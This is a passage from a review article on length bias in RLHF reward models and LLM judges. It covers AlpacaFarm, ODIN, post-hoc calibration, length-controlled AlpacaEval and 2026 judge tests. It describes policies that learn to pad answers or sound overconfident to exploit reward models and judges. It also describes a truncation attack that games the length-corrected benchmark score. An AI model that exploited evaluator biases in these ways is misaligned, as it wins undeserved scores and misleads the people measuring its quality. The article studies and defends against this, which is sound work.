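AlpacaFarm used LLaMA models of the same size but had people judge them. Dubois and colleagues used PPO to train a model on comparisons from Mechanical Turk crowdworkers. Crowdworkers then preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 55% of the time, up from 44% before the training. Its average answer grew from 278 characters to between 496 and 683, depending on how long it trained.

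The crowdworkers' judgments of other models suggest that length helped. The PPO model beat Davinci003 slightly more often than ChatGPT did (55% against 53%), although ChatGPT was far more capable. Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and it averaged 333 characters. They think the result probably reflects the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers.

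The longer answers contained more information, but some of it was false. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model answered only that the German people did. After PPO, the model described a medieval trading post, the Hohenzollern dynasty and the city's division after the Second World War, but it also called Otto von Bismarck the mayor. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether training had improved their models' knowledge or factual accuracy.

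In OpenAI's summarization project, which also used human judges, length explained only about a third of the gap in human preference between the RLHF and SFT models. But those models had little room to write longer summaries, and a share of that gap is not the same as a share of reward.

Singhal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger private models, or to developers with better comparison data, such as Meta's for Llama 2. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a much newer model of about the same size as theirs, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. With an ordinary reward, the model's answers to the prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Reinforcement learning can still inflate answers when nothing restrains their length.

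When the reward also accounted for length, the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers stayed at 1,178 tokens. A judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain this rise at almost constant length, although the judge may have other biases that the model learned to satisfy.

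## What remains of RLHF's gains when length is held equal

In the best-documented study, RLHF keeps about half to four fifths of its advantage over the SFT model when people judge the answers and researchers adjust for length. Other researchers have tried to remove the effect of length from the reward, which shortens answers and can preserve much of the gain. But it can also make models worse when a long answer is wanted, or encourage a different bad habit.

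### Human judgments adjusted for length

Lee and colleagues at Google trained one set of models on human comparisons, using OpenAI's data for summaries and Anthropic's for helpful dialogue. They trained another set using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model, here PaLM 2, makes the choices instead. Human evaluators then ranked answers from both sets against an SFT model's answers.

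To adjust for the greater length of the RLHF and RLAIF answers, Lee and colleagues fitted a regression to the evaluators' choices:

log-odds that A wins = a + b × (length of A / length of B)

Like OpenAI, they then estimated the win rate at equal length. They did this by setting the length ratio to 1. The last column of the table shows the share of the original margin above 50% that remains after this adjustment.

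| Comparison with the SFT model | Win rate | Win rate at equal length | Margin that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, summaries | 73% | 61% | 48% |
| RLHF, summaries (another evaluation) | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| RLAIF, summaries | 71% | 59% | 43% |
| RLHF, helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% | 79% |
| RLAIF, helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% | 85% |

With length held equal, RLHF's margin on summaries fell from 23 points to 11, so about half remained. On dialogue it fell only from 14 points to 11. These shares are rough, since 71% of the margin on summaries remained in the second evaluation, instead of 48%.

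The adjustment also seems to slightly understate the win rate of whichever model counts as A. RLAIF and RLHF summaries differed by only three characters on average and won equally often, yet the adjustment lowered RLAIF's win rate against RLHF from 50% to 47%. This is probably because the regression uses the ratio of the lengths rather than its logarithm. If A's summary is twice as long as B's for one post and half as long for another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. A ratio of 1 is then below average for A, even though neither model tends to write more. The 61% for RLHF summaries may be a few points too low for the same reason.

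The 61% figure may also be too low because the regression behind it, like OpenAI's, has no term for coverage, so it may attribute some of the effect of better coverage to length. The fall from 73% to 61% corresponds to a length coefficient, γ, of roughly 2.8, compared with a rough estimate of 0.6 to 1 for OpenAI's adjustment. Some of the extra length was worthless, though, since RLHF summaries often ended in stray full stops or spaces, which Lee and colleagues deleted before evaluators saw them.

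Lee and colleagues also tried Stanford's SHP dataset, but after they adjusted for length, neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the SFT model. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each reply separately, and adjusting for length raised the share of RLHF's replies judged harmless from 76% to 78%. This is consistent with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen reply tends to be shorter.

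### Why less of the reward survives

The margins that remain when length is held equal are mostly larger than the shares of reward that Singhal and colleagues found were not due to length, which ranged from 2% on WebGPT to 53% on Stack. Both sets of figures can be right, because reward models tend to exaggerate people's preference for length.

RLHF's 73% win rate on summaries is an advantage of about 1 in log-odds, of which 0.45 remained at equal length. If the reward model gave the extra length twice as much weight as people did, and everything else the same weight, only 29% of the reward gain would remain at equal length, compared with 45% of the advantage in human preferences.

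Length also grew by different amounts. The Google summaries grew by about a fifth, while PPO more than doubled the length of the WebGPT answers. A direct comparison would need both measurements on the same models and answers.

### A reward model with two scores

Adjusting win rates after training does not change what a model has learned to write. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove length from the reward before reinforcement learning began. Their reward model gives each answer a quality score and a length score. It uses the sum of the two to predict which answer raters chose, and training also minimizes

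|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This term is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score tracks length perfectly. Another term makes the two scores draw on different features of the text. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from Open Assistant. In the test data, raters chose the longer answer 66% of the time.

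| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and accuracy barely fell. But it is still wrong more than half the time when raters chose the shorter answer. These figures imply that it picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the raters.

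Chen and colleagues calculate the correlation between reward and length across answers to many prompts, whereas raters compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore show no correlation with length and still favor longer answers. If difficult prompts get long answers with low scores, those answers can cancel out, in the pooled correlation, a preference for the longer answer within each prompt. Fein and colleagues raise a similar concern about other length corrections, which may pass a test on pooled answers and still fail when a reward model is used to pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

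Even so, the trained models improved. With GPT-4 as judge, models trained with the ODIN reward model did better against the SFT model than those trained with an ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens upwards. The SFT model averaged 220. Eight college students also compared ODIN's models with models trained with a length penalty. In each comparison, both models' answers averaged about the same length, between 230 and 260 tokens, and the students preferred those from ODIN's model. Each comparison used only 60 prompts, but the matched lengths make it hard to attribute the preference to length.

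### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers can also correct an existing reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it from every score. To estimate the average at, say, 1,000 characters, they fit a line to the rewards of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length.

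Suppose answers of 1,000 characters have an average reward of 2 and answers of 2,000 characters have an average reward of 3. A short answer that scores 2.6 is 0.6 above the average for its length, and a long one that scores 3.4 is 0.4 above. The correction therefore ranks the short answer higher, even though its original reward is lower.

Subtracting all of the estimated length bias is fair only if longer answers are no better on average. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and offer a setting that subtracts only part of the bias.

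Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of chat, safety and reasoning, by an average of 3.1 points. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss was 1.0. A simple penalty per character gained 2.2 points on average. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

The team then used the corrected scores for training. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The table gives results for two of the team's four combinations of chatbot and reward model. The win rates come from length-controlled AlpacaEval, which adjusts an LLM judge's choices for length.

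| Chatbot and measure | Before DPO | Ordinary scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (FsfairX scores): adjusted win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B: average length (characters) | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B: average on eight benchmarks | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B (GRM scores): adjusted win rate | 47.0% | 63.2% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B: average length (characters) | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,780 |
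| Gemma 2 9B: average on eight benchmarks | 63.7 | 55.3 | 58.3 |

Llama's adjusted win rate more than doubled while its answers became slightly shorter than before training, so longer answers cannot explain the improvement. But part of the advantage of corrected scores over ordinary ones may arise because the training and the benchmark both discount length. DPO also lowered the benchmark averages, although by less with the corrected scores.

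*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a curve to the undeserved reward that answers get for their length. The curve rises steeply for short answers, flattens for longer ones and sometimes dips for the longest. A fixed penalty per character is correct only if every extra character adds the same undeserved reward, so a penalty that suits short answers would be too heavy for long ones.

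### Training on edited answers

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create new comparisons in which length and content vary separately, rather than correcting scores. They lengthen or shorten some versions of an answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. In other versions, they keep the length about the same but change the content, for example by replacing a correct detail with a wrong one. A classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same.

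Kim and colleagues use the first kind of edit to find choices that depend on length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a shorter one, B. If it usually switches to B when A is cut to B's length, they conclude that it chose A because it was longer. They add the shortened pair to the training data with B marked as better, along with pairs of equal length in which the original answer is marked as better than a version with worse content.

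The retrained reward model showed less length bias, and the chatbot trained with it gave more concise answers. However, no person judged B better than the shortened A. That label comes from the reward model that the method is meant to correct, so if that model misjudges content, the new data will repeat the mistake. The method also depends on the shortened answer keeping everything that mattered.

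### When the longer answer was the better one

A reward model that stops using length can look less accurate simply because picking the longer reply is often correct. In the Anthropic data that *Bias Fitting* uses, the chosen reply is longer in 58% of test pairs. Correcting for length lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the rest, and slightly lowered it overall.

But some of the loss may be real. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that some questions call for longer answers than others. They tested three methods on WebGPT: ODIN, length-balanced training data, and their own method, which adds to ODIN's two scores a third component that adjusts the weight of the length score based on the prompt. They used GPT-4o to compare each resulting model with one trained on an ordinary reward model.

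| Reward model used in training | Reward model accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) | Wins / ties / losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 198 | 16% / 34% / 50% |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 | – |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | 125 | 25% / 30% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28% / 41% / 31% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.2% | 228 | 37% / 35% / 28% |

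ODIN's model wrote answers almost as short as the SFT model's, yet it nearly tied with the ordinary RLHF model, which easily beat the SFT model. RLHF therefore seems to keep most of its gains on this dataset at close to the original length. This result is more favorable to RLHF than the 2% share of reward not due to length on the same dataset suggests, although an LLM judge made the comparisons.

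Bu and colleagues found that both corrections raised the reward model's error rate from 19% to about 45% on prompts where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these prompts "length-sensitive", but a rater may have picked the longer answer for reasons unrelated to what the prompt needs. Any reward model that stops favoring length will also make more errors on this subset.

The trained models are better evidence, because they wrote new answers to the same prompts. ODIN's model lost to the ordinary one on the length-sensitive prompts, with 26% wins and 40% losses, but beat it on the others, with 30% wins and 22% losses. If GPT-4o favored long answers regardless of the prompt, ODIN's shorter ones should have lost on both sets. This suggests that some prompts need longer answers and that ODIN's model answered those prompts less well.

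Bu and colleagues' method reduced this drawback, winning on 40% of the length-sensitive prompts and losing on 30%. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues instead trained the reward model to distinguish a preference about content from a request for a particular length. They found that fine-tuned models often failed to follow explicit length instructions, a problem that a blanket correction would not fix.

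### Newer reward models

Length bias persists in reward models tested in 2026, but it no longer always favors the longer answer. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on concise, wordy and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and found a statistically significant length bias in all five.

The oldest design, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were both of ordinary length. It usually picked the correct solution when that solution was wordy, so it was evidently responding to the extra words rather than the mathematics.

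Several newer reward models did the opposite and were less likely to pick the correct solution to a school problem when it was wordy. The newer models tested came from the Skywork family and the Allen Institute for AI, and their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues think this may have created a bias against them.

Not all recent reward models penalize length. NVIDIA's English reward model from 2025 was much less accurate when the incorrect answer was the wordy one. Whether a model favors or penalizes length seems to depend on how developers chose its training data. School mathematics also has a clear point at which an answer is complete, so a reward model that penalizes wordy solutions there could still reward padding in an essay.

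Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise solutions, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that direction before the model calculated its score. This narrowed the score gap between wordy and concise solutions both in models that favored length and in models that penalized it, whereas a length penalty could have helped only the models that favored length. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, did not fall significantly.

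### Trading one bias for another

Even a successful correction for length may create other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper by Lamparth, Fein and others, argues that when developers remove one easy way to earn reward, training may push the model towards another.

The paper's main experiment trained a small Llama 3.2 model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. Answers became shorter and expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, but did not change on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

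A length penalty directly rewards a model for dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", because they use up tokens. This may be a simpler explanation than a move to a different bias. The experiment also used one of the Skywork reward models from Fein and colleagues' test. If that model already scored wordy answers lower, the penalty added to an existing bias against length. Correcting a reward model that favored long answers might do less damage. Either way, users would get answers that sounded more certain and were less often right.

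Ordinary tests of reward models would not detect this. Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning leads the chatbot to write new ones. A reward model may show no length bias on the fixed set and still give high scores to overconfident answers that are rare in that set. The paper proves that no score calculated on the fixed set alone can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias or made answers worse, even if researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

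The paper reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Chen and colleagues did provide some evidence by testing their trained models on four benchmarks. They found no loss on any, and a gain of about two points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But those benchmarks do not measure how confident or flattering the answers had become. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using the corrected reward to train at least two different models, or to select among their answers, and then reporting changes in correctness, length, confidence and flattery.

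## Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The win rates in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* came from length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark that adjusts a model's score for answer length instead of changing the model. It estimates how often an LLM judge would prefer the model's answers to a fixed opponent's if both were the same length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced this correction, which is the best-known one for LLM judges.

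### The benchmark

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. The model under test answers each one, and so does a baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo receives the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

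AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca and AlpacaFarm. Its makers did not correct for length at first because people in their data preferred longer answers to a similar degree as the LLM judge. When AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to tune their models to the judge's preferences. Dubois and colleagues concluded that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not work on people.

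### The regression

The correction assumes that a model affects the judge's choice in two ways, directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length. To separate the two, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds that the model's answer wins = (θ of model − θ of baseline) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ of model − ψ of baseline) × γ

The θ terms stand for the general strength of the model and the baseline. For each instruction, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, extra length counts for less and less. The last term accounts for difficulty, where γ is how hard an instruction is for the baseline and ψ is how much that difficulty affects a given model's results.

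The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction with d set to zero:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over instructions of 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where z = (θ of model − θ of baseline) + (ψ of model − ψ of baseline) × γ.

In an invented example without the difficulty term, a model has a strength difference of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.61 and the predicted win rate is 55%. When its answer is two standard deviations longer, the predicted win rate rises only to 59%. At equal length it is 40%, which is the model's corrected score.

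The formula keeps two useful properties of the original win rate. The baseline still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, so if one scores 40%, the other scores 60%.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms for one model at a time, so adding a new model does not change the existing scores. Each model therefore has its own length coefficient φ, whereas Chatbot Arena's style control uses a single length coefficient for all models.

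Like Arena's regression, this regression has no term for content, so a model that writes more when it has more useful things to include gets a large separate φ. If that model's answers are usually longer than the baseline's, the correction removes some of the credit it earned for being thorough.

### Asking for brief or detailed answers

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates, in percent, for five of the six models.

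| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
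| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Its length-controlled win rate moved only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and Mixtral's length-controlled win rate hardly changed.

The gap between concise and detailed answers shrank less for the other three models. It fell from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the older GPT-4 and grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But points are a poor measure at such low win rates, and in log-odds the gap shrank by a third to two fifths for all three. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a detailed answer probably includes things that a concise one leaves out.

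Hu and colleagues ran a similar check on their GPT-4 answers, which fell into five length ranges. Across the four shortest ranges, the raw win rate more than tripled, while the corrected win rate rose only from 43.8% to 54.3%. In the longest range, the corrected win rate fell to 36.2%, even though the judge still preferred most of those answers to the baseline's. Answers in that range averaged about two and a half times the length of the baseline's, so the regression was probably fitted on few pairs of similar length, and its prediction for equal length was largely an extrapolation.

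### The truncation attack

The correction also created a new way to cheat. Someone could truncate nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the truncated answers lose and the intact ones win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%.

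Length-controlled AlpacaEval counters this attack with regularization, a penalty during fitting that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value. The regression then attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only afterwards to length. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. Even without regularization, the attack would not have been worthwhile, because the four GPT-4 versions near the top of the leaderboard had corrected scores between 30.2% and 50.0% with their answers intact.

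Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections that others had proposed. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. In the table, sensitivity is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the three prompts, relative to the size of those scores.

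| Score | Sensitivity to prompting | Points gained by truncation | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 26% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 | 0.95 |

Length balancing is easy to exploit because a few carefully chosen long answers can determine half of the score. Length normalization is the most robust to truncation, but its result is no longer a win rate.

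### What the match with Chatbot Arena shows

Dubois and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's ranking as their measure of human preference. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement is 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Removing the effect of length brought the scores closer to people's votes in Arena, even though those voters preferred longer answers. The comparison used Arena's ranking from early 2024, months before LMSYS introduced style control, so the ranking still included that preference. Suppose that one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning among voters and 0.8 with the judge. Leaving in the effect of length then produces an error of 0.6, while removing it entirely reduces the error to 0.2.

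The better match suggests that length had too much influence on the raw scores. The judge may have favored length more than voters did, or developers may have tuned their models to such a judge and added text that voters did not value. The changes in rank are consistent with the second explanation, since the models that fell furthest were open ones trained with RLHF. One of them, a Mistral model from Snorkel that generated 16 answers to each prompt and kept the best, averaged 2,616 characters per answer and fell eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and rose 20 places.

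Later comparisons with Arena were less favorable. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, used a more suitable target, an Arena ranking for difficult English prompts with style control. Its measure of agreement is based on whether two rankings confidently put pairs of models in the same order. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 83.8%, while Arena-Hard scored 94.4% even though it had no correction of its own. Arena-Hard's prompts are also difficult, which may explain part of its lead.

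*Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena. The percentages it reports suggest that it compared about ten models, which is too few for a reliable correlation. Still, the 0.98 correlation evidently does not hold for every set of models.

Researchers still use the corrected score. *AdaDPO* (2026), for example, reports it beside the raw win rate and treats a larger increase from the raw to the corrected score as a sign that a model relies less on length.

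The correction removes only the credit that the regression attributes to length, so it is not quite right to call it a penalty for long answers, as some researchers do. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that the correction may explain the low score of a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences. That model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a comparable model. If φ was accurate, the model lost only an undeserved advantage, but it may also have lost some deserved credit if its longer answers were more complete.

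### A test with people

Hu and colleagues object that the corrected score does not match what people prefer. They had 25 technology professionals and researchers with expertise in language models compare several versions of GPT-4's answers with its ordinary answers to the same 805 instructions. Five people judged each part of the data, without knowing which answer was which.

The table shows each version's win rate in percent. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. In the last two columns, reference answers of similar length replace the ordinary ones.

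| GPT-4's answers | People | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People chose the concise answers 10.8% of the time, while the corrected score was 35.2%. The raw win rate was closer to the human win rate for all three versions. Hu and colleagues conclude that length strongly affects human preferences and that adjusting for it afterwards is unreliable.

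People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did, and the difference between concise and detailed answers was at least as large for people as for the judge. So in this study the judge did not value extra length more than people did. This makes it more likely that length had too much influence on the leaderboard because models were tuned to the judge. But GPT-4's detailed answers contained more information, and people may react to padding differently from a judge.

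### Two equal-length questions

One can reply to Hu and colleagues that the corrected score is meant to estimate what the judge would choose if both answers had the same length, not how people would vote on the answers as written. It is therefore fairer to compare the score with human votes from comparisons where the reference had the same length. In those, people chose the concise answers 29.6% of the time, so the corrected score is too high by 5.6 points instead of 24.4. For the enhanced answers, it is too low by 9.5 points instead of 17.3.

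The reply works less well for the other two models in the study. For concise answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the corrected scores were 25.7% and 31.0%, but people chose those answers only 7.2% and 8.6% of the time, even against references of matched length.

However, Llama's concise answers won less often against matched references (6.1%) than against the ordinary ones (11.1%), and Qwen's results show the same pattern. This is puzzling because the shortest references should be easy to beat, since the judge preferred GPT-4's ordinary answers to them about four times in five. Without an explanation, the two models' results are only weak evidence against the correction.

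The two methods also equalize length differently. Matching compares a short answer with another short answer, while the regression predicts how the short answer would do if it were as long as the baseline's, which averages 364 words. That longer answer doesn't exist, and its quality would depend on what the model added.

The corrected score is therefore useful for comparing models on a leaderboard without rewarding the wordier one. It is a poor guide to which answers people will choose, because people compare the answers at their actual lengths.

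The length correction also applies to whole models rather than individual answers. Fein and colleagues point out that it reduces the effect of wordiness on a leaderboard but does not show whether length affects the scores of different answers to one prompt.

### Matching the length of the reference

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, uses the reference answers that GPT-4 wrote within the five length ranges. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range. For GPT-4's concise, detailed and enhanced answers, the win rates from AdapAlpaca differed from those from human judges by about one point on average.

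AdapAlpaca was used to measure how much of the gain from DPO was due to length. Tülu 2, a family of open chatbots, is available with and without DPO, and DPO made its answers about 40% longer.

| Size | Reference | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 3.6% | 8.3% | 4.7 |
| 7B | Matched | 5.8% | 9.0% | 3.2 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 4.4% | 10.8% | 6.5 |
| 13B | Matched | 8.1% | 13.2% | 5.1 |
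| 70B | Ordinary | 7.3% | 15.7% | 8.3 |
| 70B | Matched | 10.9% | 17.9% | 7.0 |

For the smallest model, DPO's gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2, about two thirds of the original. About four fifths remained for the larger models. In log-odds, which are more informative when win rates are this low, just over half of the gain remained for the two smaller models and two thirds for the largest. These shares are similar to what remained of RLHF's gains when people judged Google's models, although here GPT-4 was the judge.

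Matching also has weaknesses. Each range is 200 words wide, so a 20-word answer can still be compared with a 150-word reference. References of different lengths also differ in quality, so the win rates of a model that writes 150 words and one that writes 700 are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length may change its quality.

Neither method tests whether a model chose a suitable length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts have no single right length. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper therefore adds a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, and a judge compares the rest with a baseline that always complies. The judge can still favor the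 longer of two answers within the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49% of the time and won 29% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it 10% of the time and won 39%.

Some questions need answers far shorter than a 364-word baseline. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts that need only a few words or one line of code, such as a question about the capital of Australia. They measured how many characters a chatbot writes beyond the shortest sufficient answer. The typical excess varied about tenfold among 76 models.

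### Judges in 2026

AlpacaEval's judge is now old, and newer judges differ in how they treat length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models judge 50 pairs, each with an answer and a version nearly three times as long that was meant to add no facts. The score is the share of choices for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
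|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance, but Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favored the longer version. All five judges also recognized when length mattered, choosing complete answers 88% to 100% of the time over versions that Soumik had cut to about 40% of their length.

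The newest judges seem to favor answers without padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in each pair reached the right result, but one was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo then padded the clearer answer without adding information. For example, it added phrases such as "interestingly enough" to a short calculation of the price of a pen.

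Lukassen and colleagues called all five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, biased because they switched away from the padded answer so often. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

Calling the newer judges "biased" may be too strong. The better answer in each pair was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a judge that changed its choice may have been right. The test does show that these judges do not readily favor padding.

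Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report almost no effect of length. For each of the 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice on MT-Bench was below 0.011. They warn that this result comes from a single prompt and a single measure.

Even so, the near-zero correlations are hard to reconcile with other results. Hauptvogel and colleagues report that the longer answer wins about 70% of human comparisons on MT-Bench, and the judges tested by Norman and colleagues matched human choices 79% to 85% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated to length, a typical judge would choose the longer answer about 63% of the time, which should produce a clearly positive correlation. The near-zero values may therefore come from how the team calculated them. Even a positive correlation would not have shown a bias, because MT-Bench's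 longer answers may be better.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images as well as text, and found that some still strongly preferred a wordier version with the same meaning. A length correction estimated for one judge may therefore be wrong for another. Researchers can allow for this by refitting AlpacaEval's regression for each judge, since φ can be negative.
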